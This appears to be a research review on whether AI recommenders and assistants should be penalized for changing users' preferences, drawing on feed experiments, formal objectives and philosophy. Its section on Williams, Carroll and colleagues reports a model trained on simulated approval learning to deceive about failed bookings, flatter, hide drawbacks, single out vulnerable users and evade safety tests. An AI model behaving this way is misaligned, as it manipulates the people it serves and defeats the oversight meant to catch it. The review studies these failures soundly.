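The combined scores from this experiment mix engagement with the distances the penalty uses. Separating the two shows how well the learned model measured the change. The figures below come from subtracting the values Carroll and colleagues report for each long-horizon recommender.

| Long-horizon system | True distance from natural preferences | Estimated | True distance from initial preferences | Estimated |
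|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | 8.58 | 3.53 | 7.57 | 4.30 |
| Penalty, trained on the users | 0.71 | 1.54 | −0.93 | −0.15 |
| No penalty, trained on the model | 8.23 | 5.01 | 7.64 | 7.29 |
| Penalty, trained on the model | 1.05 | 1.37 | −0.13 | 0.84 |

The model estimated the first system's distance from natural preferences at less than half its true value, and the second system's at about twice its true value. The first distance is actually twelve times the second, but the estimates make it little more than double. A designer who had set a limit of 4 on this distance would have approved the recommender that changed its users the most. As with the combined scores, the estimates still distinguished the penalized systems from the unpenalized ones.

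The underestimate probably arose because nothing in the log resembles a recommender that pushes in one direction for ten steps. In half of the recorded sessions, the recommendations jumped around the circle at random, and in the other half they mostly showed a bit of everything. Carroll and colleagues warn that estimates can be less accurate when a new recommender produces histories very different from those in the training data. This is a problem for a safety check, because a recommender that steers people in a new way will produce such histories. A company also couldn't draw up this table, since half of the columns require knowing users' true preferences. To find out how wrong its estimates were, it would need evidence from people who had used different systems.

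### Switching a feed off, and on

Random assignment provides evidence of what a system has changed. If a coin toss decides who gets which feed, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the people with the baseline feed show how the others would have turned out with that feed.

The best-known experiments of this kind took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with the cooperation of Meta, which owns both. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of consenting users from the default feed to one that showed the newest posts first, for about three months. The researchers found that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes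 did not measurably change. According to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*, those on Facebook were less likely to like a political post or mention a candidate, but knew as much about politics and took part in it as much as before. A companion experiment removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users. They saw less political news and clicked on less partisan news, but Princeton SPIA (2023) reported no change in their political attitudes or in polarization.

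In the newest-first experiment, everyone began with the algorithm, and some people then had it switched off for three months. If the algorithm had already changed them in a lasting way, switching it off would not reveal that change. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested the effect of switching the algorithm on. They used a setting on X, formerly Twitter, that let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, and ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement. Of the 4,965 active US users who completed it, about 3,760 had been using the algorithmic feed and about 1,200 the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for an average of seven weeks.

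The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, which measure how much the participants differ from one another. For political outcomes, a positive number means a move in the conservative direction.

| Outcome | Effect of switching the algorithm on | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Following conservative accounts | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Ranking of policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
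| View that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on produced a statistically significant change in every row except the last. People who moved to the algorithmic feed were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president than those who stayed on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm off produced no significant change, although that part of the experiment had three times as many people and could have detected smaller effects.

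Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, some users began to follow them, and people kept following them when the algorithm was off. At the end of the seven weeks, the researchers compared what each group would see in a purely chronological feed. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for the group that had used the algorithm.

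Using a chronological feed to measure what an algorithm has changed is a problem because the chronological feed of a person who has used the algorithm already contains some of its influence. An auditor who tested X by switching the algorithm off would have reported that it changed nobody's views, while one who switched it on would have found an average shift of 0.12 on an index of all the political questions. Switching the algorithm off measures how much of a change wears off during the test. A penalty for induced change needs a comparison with people the algorithm hasn't yet reached, and a large platform may have few of them left. Even the 1,200 chronological users had probably been exposed to the algorithm, since X makes the algorithmic feed the default.

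The asymmetry has other possible explanations. Gauthier and colleagues didn't randomly assign the feeds people used before the experiment, and people who seek out a chronological feed may react differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for others, such as a desire for control. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, and most participants' compliance was only self-reported. The result describes one platform during one summer, and X can change its algorithm at any time.

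This kind of experiment also doesn't provide the number that the penalty in a training objective requires. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that amount, or that one person in eight moved by a whole standard deviation and the rest didn't move. Random assignment doesn't show which happened, because each person was in only one group. The experiment may be most useful as a check on a simulation. If a learned model of X's users had predicted an average shift of 0.01, the experiment would have given the model's designers good reason to distrust its predictions for individuals too.

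### Preferences, beliefs and behavior in the feed experiments

None of these outcomes measures only what people want. Time on the platform, clicks and followed accounts are behaviors. Followed accounts come closest to what Carroll and colleagues mean by preferences, since they reflect which content a person chooses. Views on the Trump investigations combine beliefs about what prosecutors did with judgments about whether it was right. Partisanship and feelings toward the other party reflect identity and emotion.

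The ranking of policy priorities looks most like a preference in the ordinary sense, but it can change when only a user's beliefs have changed. She might move crime up her list because she now cares more about safety, or because a run of posts has convinced her, perhaps wrongly, that crime is rising. Researchers could separate the two by showing everyone the same crime figures before asking for the ranking. If the difference between the groups then disappeared, it had come from beliefs.

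Partisanship did not change in any of these experiments, but this is weak evidence about long-term effects. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, a summary from the University of St.Gallen, the institution of one of the researchers, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, while political identity may take much longer to change than an experiment of several weeks allows. A recommender used for ten years could have effects that no experiment of this length would detect.

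### People who change their answers unaided

People also give different answers on different days when no system has tried to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, measured how often this happens with a serious moral question. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient was described by eight features, such as number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. A session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

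On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They did so more often when the question involved more trade-offs between the patients. This inconsistency adds a lot of noise to any before-and-after comparison. If a person departs from her usual answer at random with probability q, and researchers ask her once before she uses a system and once after, her two answers will differ with probability 2q(1 − q). That is 11 percent when q is 6 percent and 32 percent when q is 20 percent. Researchers who used her initial answers as the baseline would attribute all of these differences to the system.

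Some of the instability was more than noise. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions. The predictions agreed less as more time passed between sessions, though only slightly on average. Some people increasingly relied on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they really thought by answering the questions, in which case a survey meant to measure preferences can also help create them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices, even one covering several sessions, can't show which happened because it leaves out people's reasons.

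Keswani and colleagues used these answers to train separate models for each participant. One type of model made mistakes 16 percentage points more often for participants whose repeated answers and fitted models were both unstable than for those who were stable on both measures. Its errors for the unstable group also grew with time since training, clearly so in three of four tests. Similarly, if a company compared a user's current clicks with a frozen model of her earlier tastes, the gap would widen month by month, and part of it would have causes other than the recommender.

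A control group solves this problem for averages. In the X experiment, people in both groups had moods and second thoughts, and both took the same surveys, so these effects largely cancel out. They don't cancel when designers calculate a penalty for each user from the size of the gap between two estimates. Suppose a reader's actual interest equals her baseline interest, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, with equal probability. Half of the time the errors match and the gap is zero, and the other half it is 0.2. The average penalty is therefore 0.1 even though the system hasn't changed her interest. That is the same penalty the news service incurred, measured against the no-service baseline, for bringing its reader to 0.6.

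Ordinary changes of mood can raise the penalty under Carroll and colleagues' distance formula, even though the formula keeps the sign of each difference and so might be expected to average out random errors. For example, suppose a reader wakes up each day wanting either dry journalism or sensational news, with equal chance, whatever any recommender does. She picks the kind she wants that day, which is worth 1 to her. In the baseline, a separate coin toss would have determined her mood on the same day, so the article she picked would have been worth 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5. The distance is therefore 0.5 a day, although nothing has influenced her. A recommender could avoid this penalty by showing her only articles halfway between the two kinds, which have the same value in either mood but never give her quite what she wants.

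### Language models trained on users' approval

For language models, the evidence comes from a different kind of experiment, which examines a model's behavior after training and involves no human users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users, played by other language models that rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on the replies with especially good or bad ratings, then ran another round. They wrote some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies, as they expected some real users would, for instance because people enjoy being agreed with or can't see everything the system does.

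The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well almost everywhere, but within a few rounds it had learned harmful behavior in all four kinds of conversation. The table's last column is an interpretation of what each behavior would affect in a real person.

| Conversation | What the model learned | What it would act on |
|---|---|---|
| The user is tempted by a harmful habit | To encourage the habit | A wish the user already has |
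| A booking fails where the user can't see it | To claim success, or to raise doubts about the trip | Beliefs about facts, or the wish to travel |
| The user is undecided about a harmful act | To leave out the drawbacks | Beliefs about consequences, and through them the decision |
| The user asks a political question | To agree strongly with the view it implies | Confidence in an existing opinion |

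Most of this is flattery or deception about facts. After the false booking confirmation, the user wants the same flight as before but believes something untrue about it. The third case comes closer to changing what someone wants, because the simulated user becomes much more likely to do something she was unsure about. But the model does this by hiding information, so her underlying wishes may be the same. Researchers could test this with a real person by telling her the missing facts some weeks later. If she then regretted the decision, the model had changed her beliefs. Her preferences had probably changed as well if she understood the facts and still wanted to carry on.

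Williams and colleagues didn't follow anyone for that long, even in simulation. The conversations had one or two exchanges, and the researchers call the simulated feedback on harmful acts unrealistic. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how much a chatbot changes people, but it shows that training on approval can teach a model to influence people in harmful ways without anyone intending it.

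The experiment also suggests that such influence will be hard to measure. In a further test with the first kind of conversation, Williams and colleagues made only a small minority of the simulated users vulnerable. Even when that minority was 2 percent, the model learned to recognize them from background information and treated everyone else normally. If a chatbot like this moved 2 percent of its users by a full standard deviation on some attitude and didn't affect the rest, the average would shift by 0.02 standard deviations. The experiment on X, with almost 5,000 people, could not have distinguished that from zero. An auditor would have to examine vulnerable users separately, after first learning what made them vulnerable.

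Standard tests of the model itself were little help. On evaluations for flattery and toxic language, the harmful models often scored no worse than the original. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, scores on safety evaluations improved, but the harmful behavior declined only a little. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. An auditor could not rely on the model's written reasoning either. When the researchers gave the trained models a private space to reason before answering, the reasoning mostly consisted of justifications for whatever the training had rewarded, so it might present steering a user as helping her.

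## Why baseline preferences can be the wrong judge

Suppose a company could measure without error what each user wants now and what she would have wanted without its service. It would still have to decide whether to judge the service by those baseline preferences. Carroll and colleagues take up this question in a 2024 paper. They assume that the designer knows every cognitive state a person could reach, how the person would score events in each one, and how the system's actions lead from one to another. Even with this knowledge, each of the eight objectives they compare either rewards questionable influence in some cases or is so cautious that it often permits nothing.

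### Eight objectives

The objectives differ in which self's scores count. A "self" is the person in one cognitive state, such as Bob before or after the conspiracy videos.

Two of the objectives use baseline preferences. *Initial reward* scores every step by the preferences the person started with:

U_IR = Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that step if the system had stayed idle. Chance may affect how those preferences develop, so the formula averages over the possibilities:

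U_NS = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

*Constrained real-time reward* scores each step by the person's actual preferences at that step, but it only allows policies that leave the course of those preferences exactly as it would have been:

maximize E[Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] subject to P(θ-sequence | π) = P(θ-sequence | π_noop).

*ParetoUD* is the group's own proposal. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total for policy π when self θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

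EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

which means that no self the person could become would prefer the system to do nothing. ParetoUD accepts a policy from this set if no other policy in the set is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

The other four are simpler:

- *Real-time reward* scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, with no constraint on influence.
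- *Final reward* scores the whole course of events by the preferences the person ends up with.
- *Myopic reward* counts only the current step, scored by current preferences.
- *Privileged reward* scores everything by one self that the designer considers the right one, such as a better-informed version of the person.

Several of these resemble common practice. Carroll and colleagues liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, because raters judge a reply after it has affected them. A chatbot trained this way can earn higher ratings by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

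### Derek's ambition

Derek dreams of being a poet but would hate the life. At each step, his AI assistant can encourage him to write or leave him alone. With encouragement, he becomes a poet by the next step and is unhappy. When the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the unhappy Derek scores each step as a poet at −10. Suppose that the ambitious Derek scores each step as a poet at +10, and that both score a step without poetry at 0. The table covers ten steps. He is never a poet in the first one, because encouragement takes a step to work.

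| Assistant's plan | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Preferences at each step | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Encourage him at every step | 90 | 90 | −90 | −90 |
| Encourage him, but stop at the last step | 90 | 90 | −90 | 90 |

An assistant judged by Derek's initial preferences pushes him into poetry. So does one judged by his natural preferences, because if left alone he would go on dreaming of being a poet. In both cases the assistant turns an ambitious man into an unhappy one, changing the preferences it was supposed to respect. Neither standard limits how much he might suffer. If the unhappy Derek scored each step at −1,000, the total by his preferences at the time would be −9,000, and the assistant would still get 90.

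Surprisingly, a system that ignores changes in preferences can still cause them. The assistant gets no reward for changing Derek's mind as such, but it can't give him the kind of life he wants without changing his mind.

Under final reward, the best plan is to encourage Derek for nine steps and then stop, so that he is ambitious again when he does the scoring and approves of years he hated at the time.

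Someone who favors initial preferences could answer that Derek knew he might be unhappy. In the example, being a poet is his greatest ambition even if it wouldn't make him happy, and plenty of people choose a hard life for something they care about. If he had asked for help on those terms, encouraging him for a while might be reasonable. But the assistant keeps pushing after he becomes unhappy and wants to stop, because his wishes no longer affect its score, and that is harder to defend.

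Initial preferences can also hold someone back. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Natural-shifts reward would account for his later doubts, but only as they would have arisen without the chatbot. If he would have needed ten years to start doubting, the chatbot would get no extra reward for helping him sooner.

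### When only inaction is allowed

Constrained real-time reward protects Derek, because encouraging him would change his preferences. But the constraint applies equally to a tutoring program that leads a pupil to enjoy algebra a year earlier than she would have. It also has no threshold, so it rules out any policy that even slightly changes the probability of a later preference, which would make it hard for a news service to show anyone an article.

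Unambiguous desirability is looser in principle because it permits influence that every self approves of, but in practice it gives every self a veto. Diana, the tired woman with the AI personal trainer, scores a step at 10 if the trainer leaves her alone and −100 if it nudges her. Once energized, she scores being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100. Over ten steps, the tired Diana gives inaction a total of 100 and one nudge followed by nine steps alone a total of −10. One nudge therefore fails the test, even though the energized Diana would score ten nudges at 1,000 and inaction at −1,000. Even a 1 percent chance of one nudge would lower the tired Diana's expected total by 1.1, which is enough for a veto.

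Each self added to the list, even an idealized one that the person could never become, can rule out policies but can't permit new ones. Inaction always passes, because no self can prefer inaction to inaction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy left, and suggest that this may be a reason to question whether to build the system at all.

Sometimes the test permits influence that looks harmful. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but thinks he should drink two, so he scores his current intake at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI system can raise his aim to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. His original self scores two units at 0. His anxious self scores them at −5, because he worries and still misses his target, but he would score one unit even lower.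 Both selves prefer two units to one, so the policy passes and ParetoUD selects it, even though Charlie's score for his own daily intake has fallen from −1 to −5.

Every self in this example compares amounts of water while holding its own anxiety fixed, so no self's score includes the harm of becoming anxious. Carroll and colleagues describe ParetoUD as guaranteeing no harm to any self, but the guarantee covers only harm that the scores measure. They acknowledge that their model lets people evaluate a change from one self to another only indirectly, and suggest that later versions could let people score such changes directly.

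### Verdicts on five examples

Carroll and colleagues work out the best policies for all eight objectives in five examples and give each a rough verdict. The table summarizes the results for a Bob who has not yet seen the videos, a Diana who starts out tired, and readers who start out trusting. It omits privileged reward because its results depend on which self the designer picks. "Idle" in the clickbait column means showing proper articles, which Carroll and colleagues treat as the default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

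| Objective | Bob's videos | Derek's poetry | Clickbait | Diana's trainer | Charlie's water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Acts: bad | Idle: good | Acts only at the last step: good | Acts: unclear | Idle: fairly good |
| Final | Acts: bad | Acts until the last step: bad | Idle: good | Acts: unclear | Idle: fairly good |
| Initial | Idle: good | Acts: bad | Acts: bad | Idle: fairly good | Acts: unclear |
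| Natural shifts | Idle: good | Acts: bad | Acts: bad | Idle: fairly good | Acts: unclear |
| Constrained real-time | Idle: good | Idle: good | Idle: good | Idle: fairly good | Idle: fairly good |
| Myopic | Idle: good | Acts: bad | Acts: bad | Idle: fairly good | Acts: bad |
| ParetoUD | Idle: good | Idle: good | Idle: good | Idle: fairly good | Acts: unclear |

The verdicts are the researchers' own moral judgments, which they tell readers not to treat as ground truth. When several policies are equally good under an objective, the researchers list the one that seems least desirable.

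Both objectives based on baseline preferences do badly in the Derek and clickbait cases. Initial reward also depends on the preferences the person starts with. If Bob had already been a believer when the system began interacting with him, it would have kept him one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid a verdict of "bad", mostly by staying idle. Constrained real-time reward is idle in all five examples and ParetoUD in four. Every idle policy in the table is rated at least "fairly good", because inaction does no great harm in any of the examples. The worst result is that Diana stays on the sofa. Suppose a sixth example had a pupil who resents her tutor for a month and is grateful for the rest of her life. Both cautious objectives would leave her untaught, and few people would call that good. The table is therefore better evidence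 against baseline preferences than for the cautious alternatives.

### An argument from disagreement

The examples support a general argument with three premises:

1. A person's different selves disagree about what the system should do, so no policy is best by all their scores.
2. An objective that ranks policies has to decide how much each self's scores count, even if the answer for some of them is zero.
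3. No way of deciding this is neutral, because nothing in the scores determines whose should count.

A designer who adopts any of these objectives, including one based on baseline preferences, therefore makes a value judgment that cannot be derived from data about the person.

The disagreement between selves would be only apparent if each person had one true set of preferences and her changing scores were that set distorted by moods and biases. Better inference might then recover the set. Carroll and colleagues doubt that such a set exists, and doubt even more that anyone could find it. Finding it would require a person to give her opinions in a perfect state of mind, and they cite the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose 1952 account of an ideal observer required omniscience.

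Kanwal and Tran review research in psychology and economics on four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. These layers can conflict at the same moment, so if they are right, baseline preferences are not a single standard even at one instant. The research also suggests that people often construct preferences while answering questions about them, so it may not always make sense to assume that a designer knows the baseline exactly.

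The second premise applies to ParetoUD too, even though ParetoUD never adds one self's scores to another's. It still determines how much each self counts, by letting any of them block a policy that all the others want. It also resolves disagreements between them by having the system do nothing.

Carroll and colleagues defend the third premise with the examples of Bob and Diana. The two examples are mathematically identical, but many people would side with the original Bob and the energized Diana. Carroll and colleagues then imagine a single problem that starts at random in one example or the other. An objective that relies only on the numbers must treat both the same way, so it will get one of them wrong according to those intuitions.

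One could object that the numbers omit morally relevant facts, such as whether the videos deceive Bob. Carroll and colleagues concede that their result partly depends on such omissions, but they answer that designers will rarely be able to record everything morally relevant and express it as rewards. The designers of a social media service, for example, would have to decide which hobbies, holidays and political parties it may steer people toward. This difficulty is practical, so a richer description might still justify one weighting over another. The premise is strongest for general rules that a designer applies everywhere without looking at the details of each case.

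Even if no weighting is neutral, some may still be much better than others. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it, and societies hold elections even though theorems show that no voting rule is perfect. They suggest aiming for trade-offs that people find acceptable instead of trying to prove one optimal.

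Later work has taken up the first part of the argument more readily than the rest. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, finds that recent studies share the idea that alignment should respond to gradual changes in norms, tasks and expectations rather than rely on a fixed snapshot of preferences. This idea counts against initial reward. But a system that followed every gradual change would also follow the ones it had caused, so designers who took the survey's advice would still have to decide which selves to follow.

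### Parfit on desires a person has lost

A designer who can't be neutral needs reasons to trust a person's preferences at some times more than at others. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) examines the view that a rational person should give equal weight to all the desires she has over her life.

Parfit's own poet case differs from the one Carroll and colleagues adapted from it. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this even if his desires later changed. The desire then faded, although he never decided that poetry mattered less. He asks whether his past desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and thinks most people would find that hard to believe. Nobody steered him away from poetry, and he doesn't suppose that being a poet would have made him miserable. His case is about whether a desire still gives someone a reason to act after they have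 lost it, whereas in the adapted case Derek has the desire at the outset and loses it by getting what he wants.

Some desires matter only while we still have them. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to swim only if she still feels like it then. Parfit therefore concentrates on desires that aren't conditional on the person still having them. Suppose that for fifty years a man's strongest desires are that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviors, and he pays regularly into a fund for it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about Venice. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, his fifty years of caring may outweigh everything he will want in his few remaining years. Giving past desires the same weight as present and future ones would then make it irrational for him to stop paying, although he doesn't want to go on and never will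 again.

An assistant that managed his money by his initial preferences would keep paying. Most people's reaction to the Venice case therefore counts against always judging by a person's initial preferences. The question is still open, because Luper's *Past Desires and the Dead* raises doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about.

Parfit also offers some support for using baselines. He distinguishes a change in someone's values from the fading of a desire, and accepts that a change of values can be a corruption. Someone who expects her judgment to get worse should give more weight to her earlier values. If a recommender has converted Bob with false stories, his earlier values may deserve priority for this reason. But a baseline formula gives earlier values the same priority whether or not the change was a corruption, even when someone changed her mind after reading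 a good book that the system recommended.

Future values raise a different problem. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who values risk, spontaneity and strong emotions expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man should give priority to the values he now accepts, because giving the same weight to ideals he considers worthless would be irrational, and perhaps impossible. By this reasoning, the original Bob doesn't have to give any weight to what he would think as a conspiracy theorist.

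Following current preferences seems to favor the initial ones, but only at the start, because current preferences change. Suppose Derek's assistant makes a new plan at every step according to the preferences he holds at that moment. When Derek is ambitious, he wants to be a poet, so the assistant encourages him. When he is unhappy, he wants to stop, so it leaves him alone and his ambition returns. Over ten steps, he becomes a poet and gives it up five times, for a total of −50 by his preferences at each step. Following current preferences may therefore be a poor rule for an assistant that makes thousands of decisions, even if it is a good rule for a single decision.

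Natural preferences also lack support from the theories Parfit discusses, which weigh desires that a person has at some time in her life. Once a system has changed someone, the preferences she would have had without it are ones she has never held. If they should still guide how the system treats her, there must be some other reason, such as a right to develop without interference.

### Averages of selves

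Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book manuscript published the following year, proposes combining the values of a person's different selves. He wrote it after spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His current values might have favored staying child-free, while his values as a parent might have favored adopting. In a later blog post, he explains that a person in this position should treat himself as a collective of selves with different values. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, a forum draft that applies the theory to AI systems whose own goals may change, quotes his rule that the value of an outcome is a weighted average of the values the person's selves give it, and that the person should choose the option with the highest expected value by that average.

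For Derek, let w be the weight of his ambitious self and 1 − w the weight of his unhappy self. A step as a poet is then worth

10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10,

and a step without poetry is worth 0. The assistant should encourage him if w is more than one half, and leave him alone if it is less. If the ambitious Derek scored the poet's life at 20 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to one third, because a self that uses bigger numbers has a bigger say. The average therefore requires a common scale for the two Dereks as well as a choice of weights.

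A University of Bristol project description presents working out how to set the weights as the major task of Pettigrew's book. Pettigrew agrees with the argument from disagreement that selves differ and that someone has to weigh them. His approach makes the choice of weights explicit, an advantage over a formula that implicitly gives the initial self all the weight, but it doesn't determine what w a company should use for Derek. If a company gave more weight to selves that last longer, its system could also gain by creating a contented self early and keeping it in place.

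Parfit's discussion raises a problem for any average of this kind. Someone who thinks it arrogant to trust his present values over his future ones has the same reason to doubt that his own values are better than other people's. That doubt supports giving equal weight to every well-informed and rational person, not just to one person's selves at different times. But a company may reasonably consider only one user's selves, because an assistant works for a particular user.

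The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Choice*. Becoming a parent, she writes, often changes people deeply, including what they prefer. On her account, a person can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for her, so she can't properly assign it a value. She can learn from other people's reports that she will probably be happier, but not what that life would be like from the inside.

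This difficulty affects an AI system less than it affects the person. A system trained on the records of many former poets might predict Derek's scores quite well, and could calculate the average without knowing what misery feels like. But the difficulty returns if the system asks Derek for permission, because he would be agreeing to a life he can't yet imagine, and agreeing as the self that finds it attractive. Good predictions would make the average more accurate but wouldn't make his consent much better informed.

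### How much toy examples can prove

Carroll and colleagues argue that one clear failure is enough to show that an objective isn't safe everywhere, even though the people and payoffs in their examples are invented. They also consider the payoffs plausible as the scores that people in those states of mind would give each outcome if asked.

One example is based on the cooking game *Overcooked*, in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate and earns 25 points. The person also gets θ points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, where θ is her current taste for onions. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. Suppose she starts out caring only about plates. If the robot optimizes real-time reward, it can gain by blocking her way to the plates until she gives in and learns to like onions,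 because each soup needs more onions than plates. If it optimizes for her initial preferences, it has a reason to keep her from ever touching an onion, in case she starts to like onions.

The payoffs indicate how strong the robot's incentive is. Someone who loves onions gets at most 3 points per soup from her favorite task, and someone who loves plates gets 1, so turning a plate lover into an onion lover adds at most 2 points per soup. If the blocking loses the pair a single soup, worth 26 points including her plate, the robot needs at least 13 more soups to make up for it, so the incentive would disappear in a short game. We can therefore learn little about how often a failure will happen from a proof that it is possible, and Carroll and colleagues call for studies with data from real people.

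The examples suggest when it is risky to judge a system by baseline preferences. Derek's assistant goes wrong because what he wants would itself change him. Most requests to a news service or a cooking assistant aren't like that, so judging the system by baseline preferences may do no harm. The risk is greater when someone asks for help with starting a family, joining a religious order or training for an Olympic team, since any of these could change the preferences that led her to ask.

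## Which induced changes should escape the penalty

Suppose a pupil's interest in politics would have stayed at 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, if she had never used an AI tutor. The tutor explains how laws are made and what the parties want, and her interest rises to 0.7. Another system raises it to the same level with invented scandals. If the penalty equals the difference between 0.3 and her final interest, both systems lose 0.4. Changing the penalty's weight changes both losses equally, so no weight can deter the invented scandals without also deterring the teaching. A duller tutor that raised her interest only to 0.4 would lose just 0.1. Under an inaction baseline, a tutor could even reduce its penalty by putting her off politics again after the exam.

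An exemption for good teaching has to rest on some difference between the two cases, and designers have to be able to check it.

### Diana's trainer and Bob's videos

The scores people give to a system's actions aren't enough to determine which induced changes should escape the penalty. Diana's AI trainer, which nudges her off the couch against her wishes at the time, has the same structure and scores as Bob's conspiracy videos, so any formula that exempts the trainer based on those scores must also exempt the videos.

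Many readers still approve of the trainer and not of the videos. Carroll and colleagues consider whether this is because the energized Diana better represents her "higher self". But they warn that nudging her may be paternalistic, because she may be right to want some peace. If she were on the couch after two nights awake with a sick child, her scores could be the same, but the case for nudging her would be much weaker.

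A defender of the trainer could point out that Diana will be glad afterwards, that she wishes she were more active, that she set up the trainer herself, or that its nudges are honest and easy to ignore. Philosophers and economists have developed each of these reasons into a test. Much of their debate concerns nudges by governments and employers. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any option, such as by listing the healthiest dishes first on a menu.

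### Approval before and after a change

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book *Nudge* popularized the practice, ask whether a nudge leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, Pettigrew explains that under this test a government may nudge someone who would agree to the nudge afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant information, and freedom from biases and muddled thinking.

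These conditions help with Bob, who approves of the videos because he believes false things. With full information, he would presumably stop believing them and object. The conditions help much less when a change affects what people care about. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, imagines being firmly against adopting a child. The government wears him down with subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until he adopts. He comes to love the child and is glad of the campaign when he learns about it. He isn't wrong about any fact, so the campaign meets the conditions. By the same reasoning, almost any method would be acceptable if the resulting attachment was strong enough.

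Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, acknowledges that the test is ambiguous. It works well when a nudge helps people act on clear preferences they already had, but it is harder to apply when the nudge produces the preference by which they later judge it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find that the test may have no single answer for life-changing experiences, because people might be happy with whichever option they chose. They suggest that measures of welfare might settle such cases, despite serious doubts about whether the lives that would follow from each option can be compared.

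Scholars disagree about what Paul and Sunstein argued in an earlier paper (2019). Pettigrew credits them with raising the problem of transformative experiences. Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, read them as defending approval after the fact, and object that this would permit manipulation. Fabian and Dold give the example of a cafeteria that switches to smaller plates to reduce food waste. The smaller plates may have introduced a new bias, because people take plate size as a hint about how much it is normal to eat. Yet customers are as satisfied as before, which looks like approval.

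Exempting every change that users later approve of would also give an AI system an incentive to make users approve, because it could then avoid the penalty. The final-reward objective creates the same incentive.

A stricter test requires approval both before and after the change. It rules out the adoption campaign, since the man was against adopting at the start. The Open for Debate post describes a different case, in which this test gives the wrong result. Pettigrew and the philosopher Krister Bykvist have each used a version of that case. The numbers here are only illustrative.

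| | Value he gives to being a parent | Value he gives to staying child-free |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice, and later if he stays child-free | 90 | 85 |
| After he becomes a parent | 20 | 10 |

He ranks parenthood higher at both times, so a nudge toward it passes the test of unambiguous desirability. Charlie's anxiety about water passed for a similar reason. Yet the nudge takes him from a life he would have valued at 85 to one he values at 20. A designer could block this nudge by adding the condition that the changed person must value his life about as highly as the unchanged person would have valued his. But that condition requires a common scale for the two selves, and nobody has a neutral way to set one.

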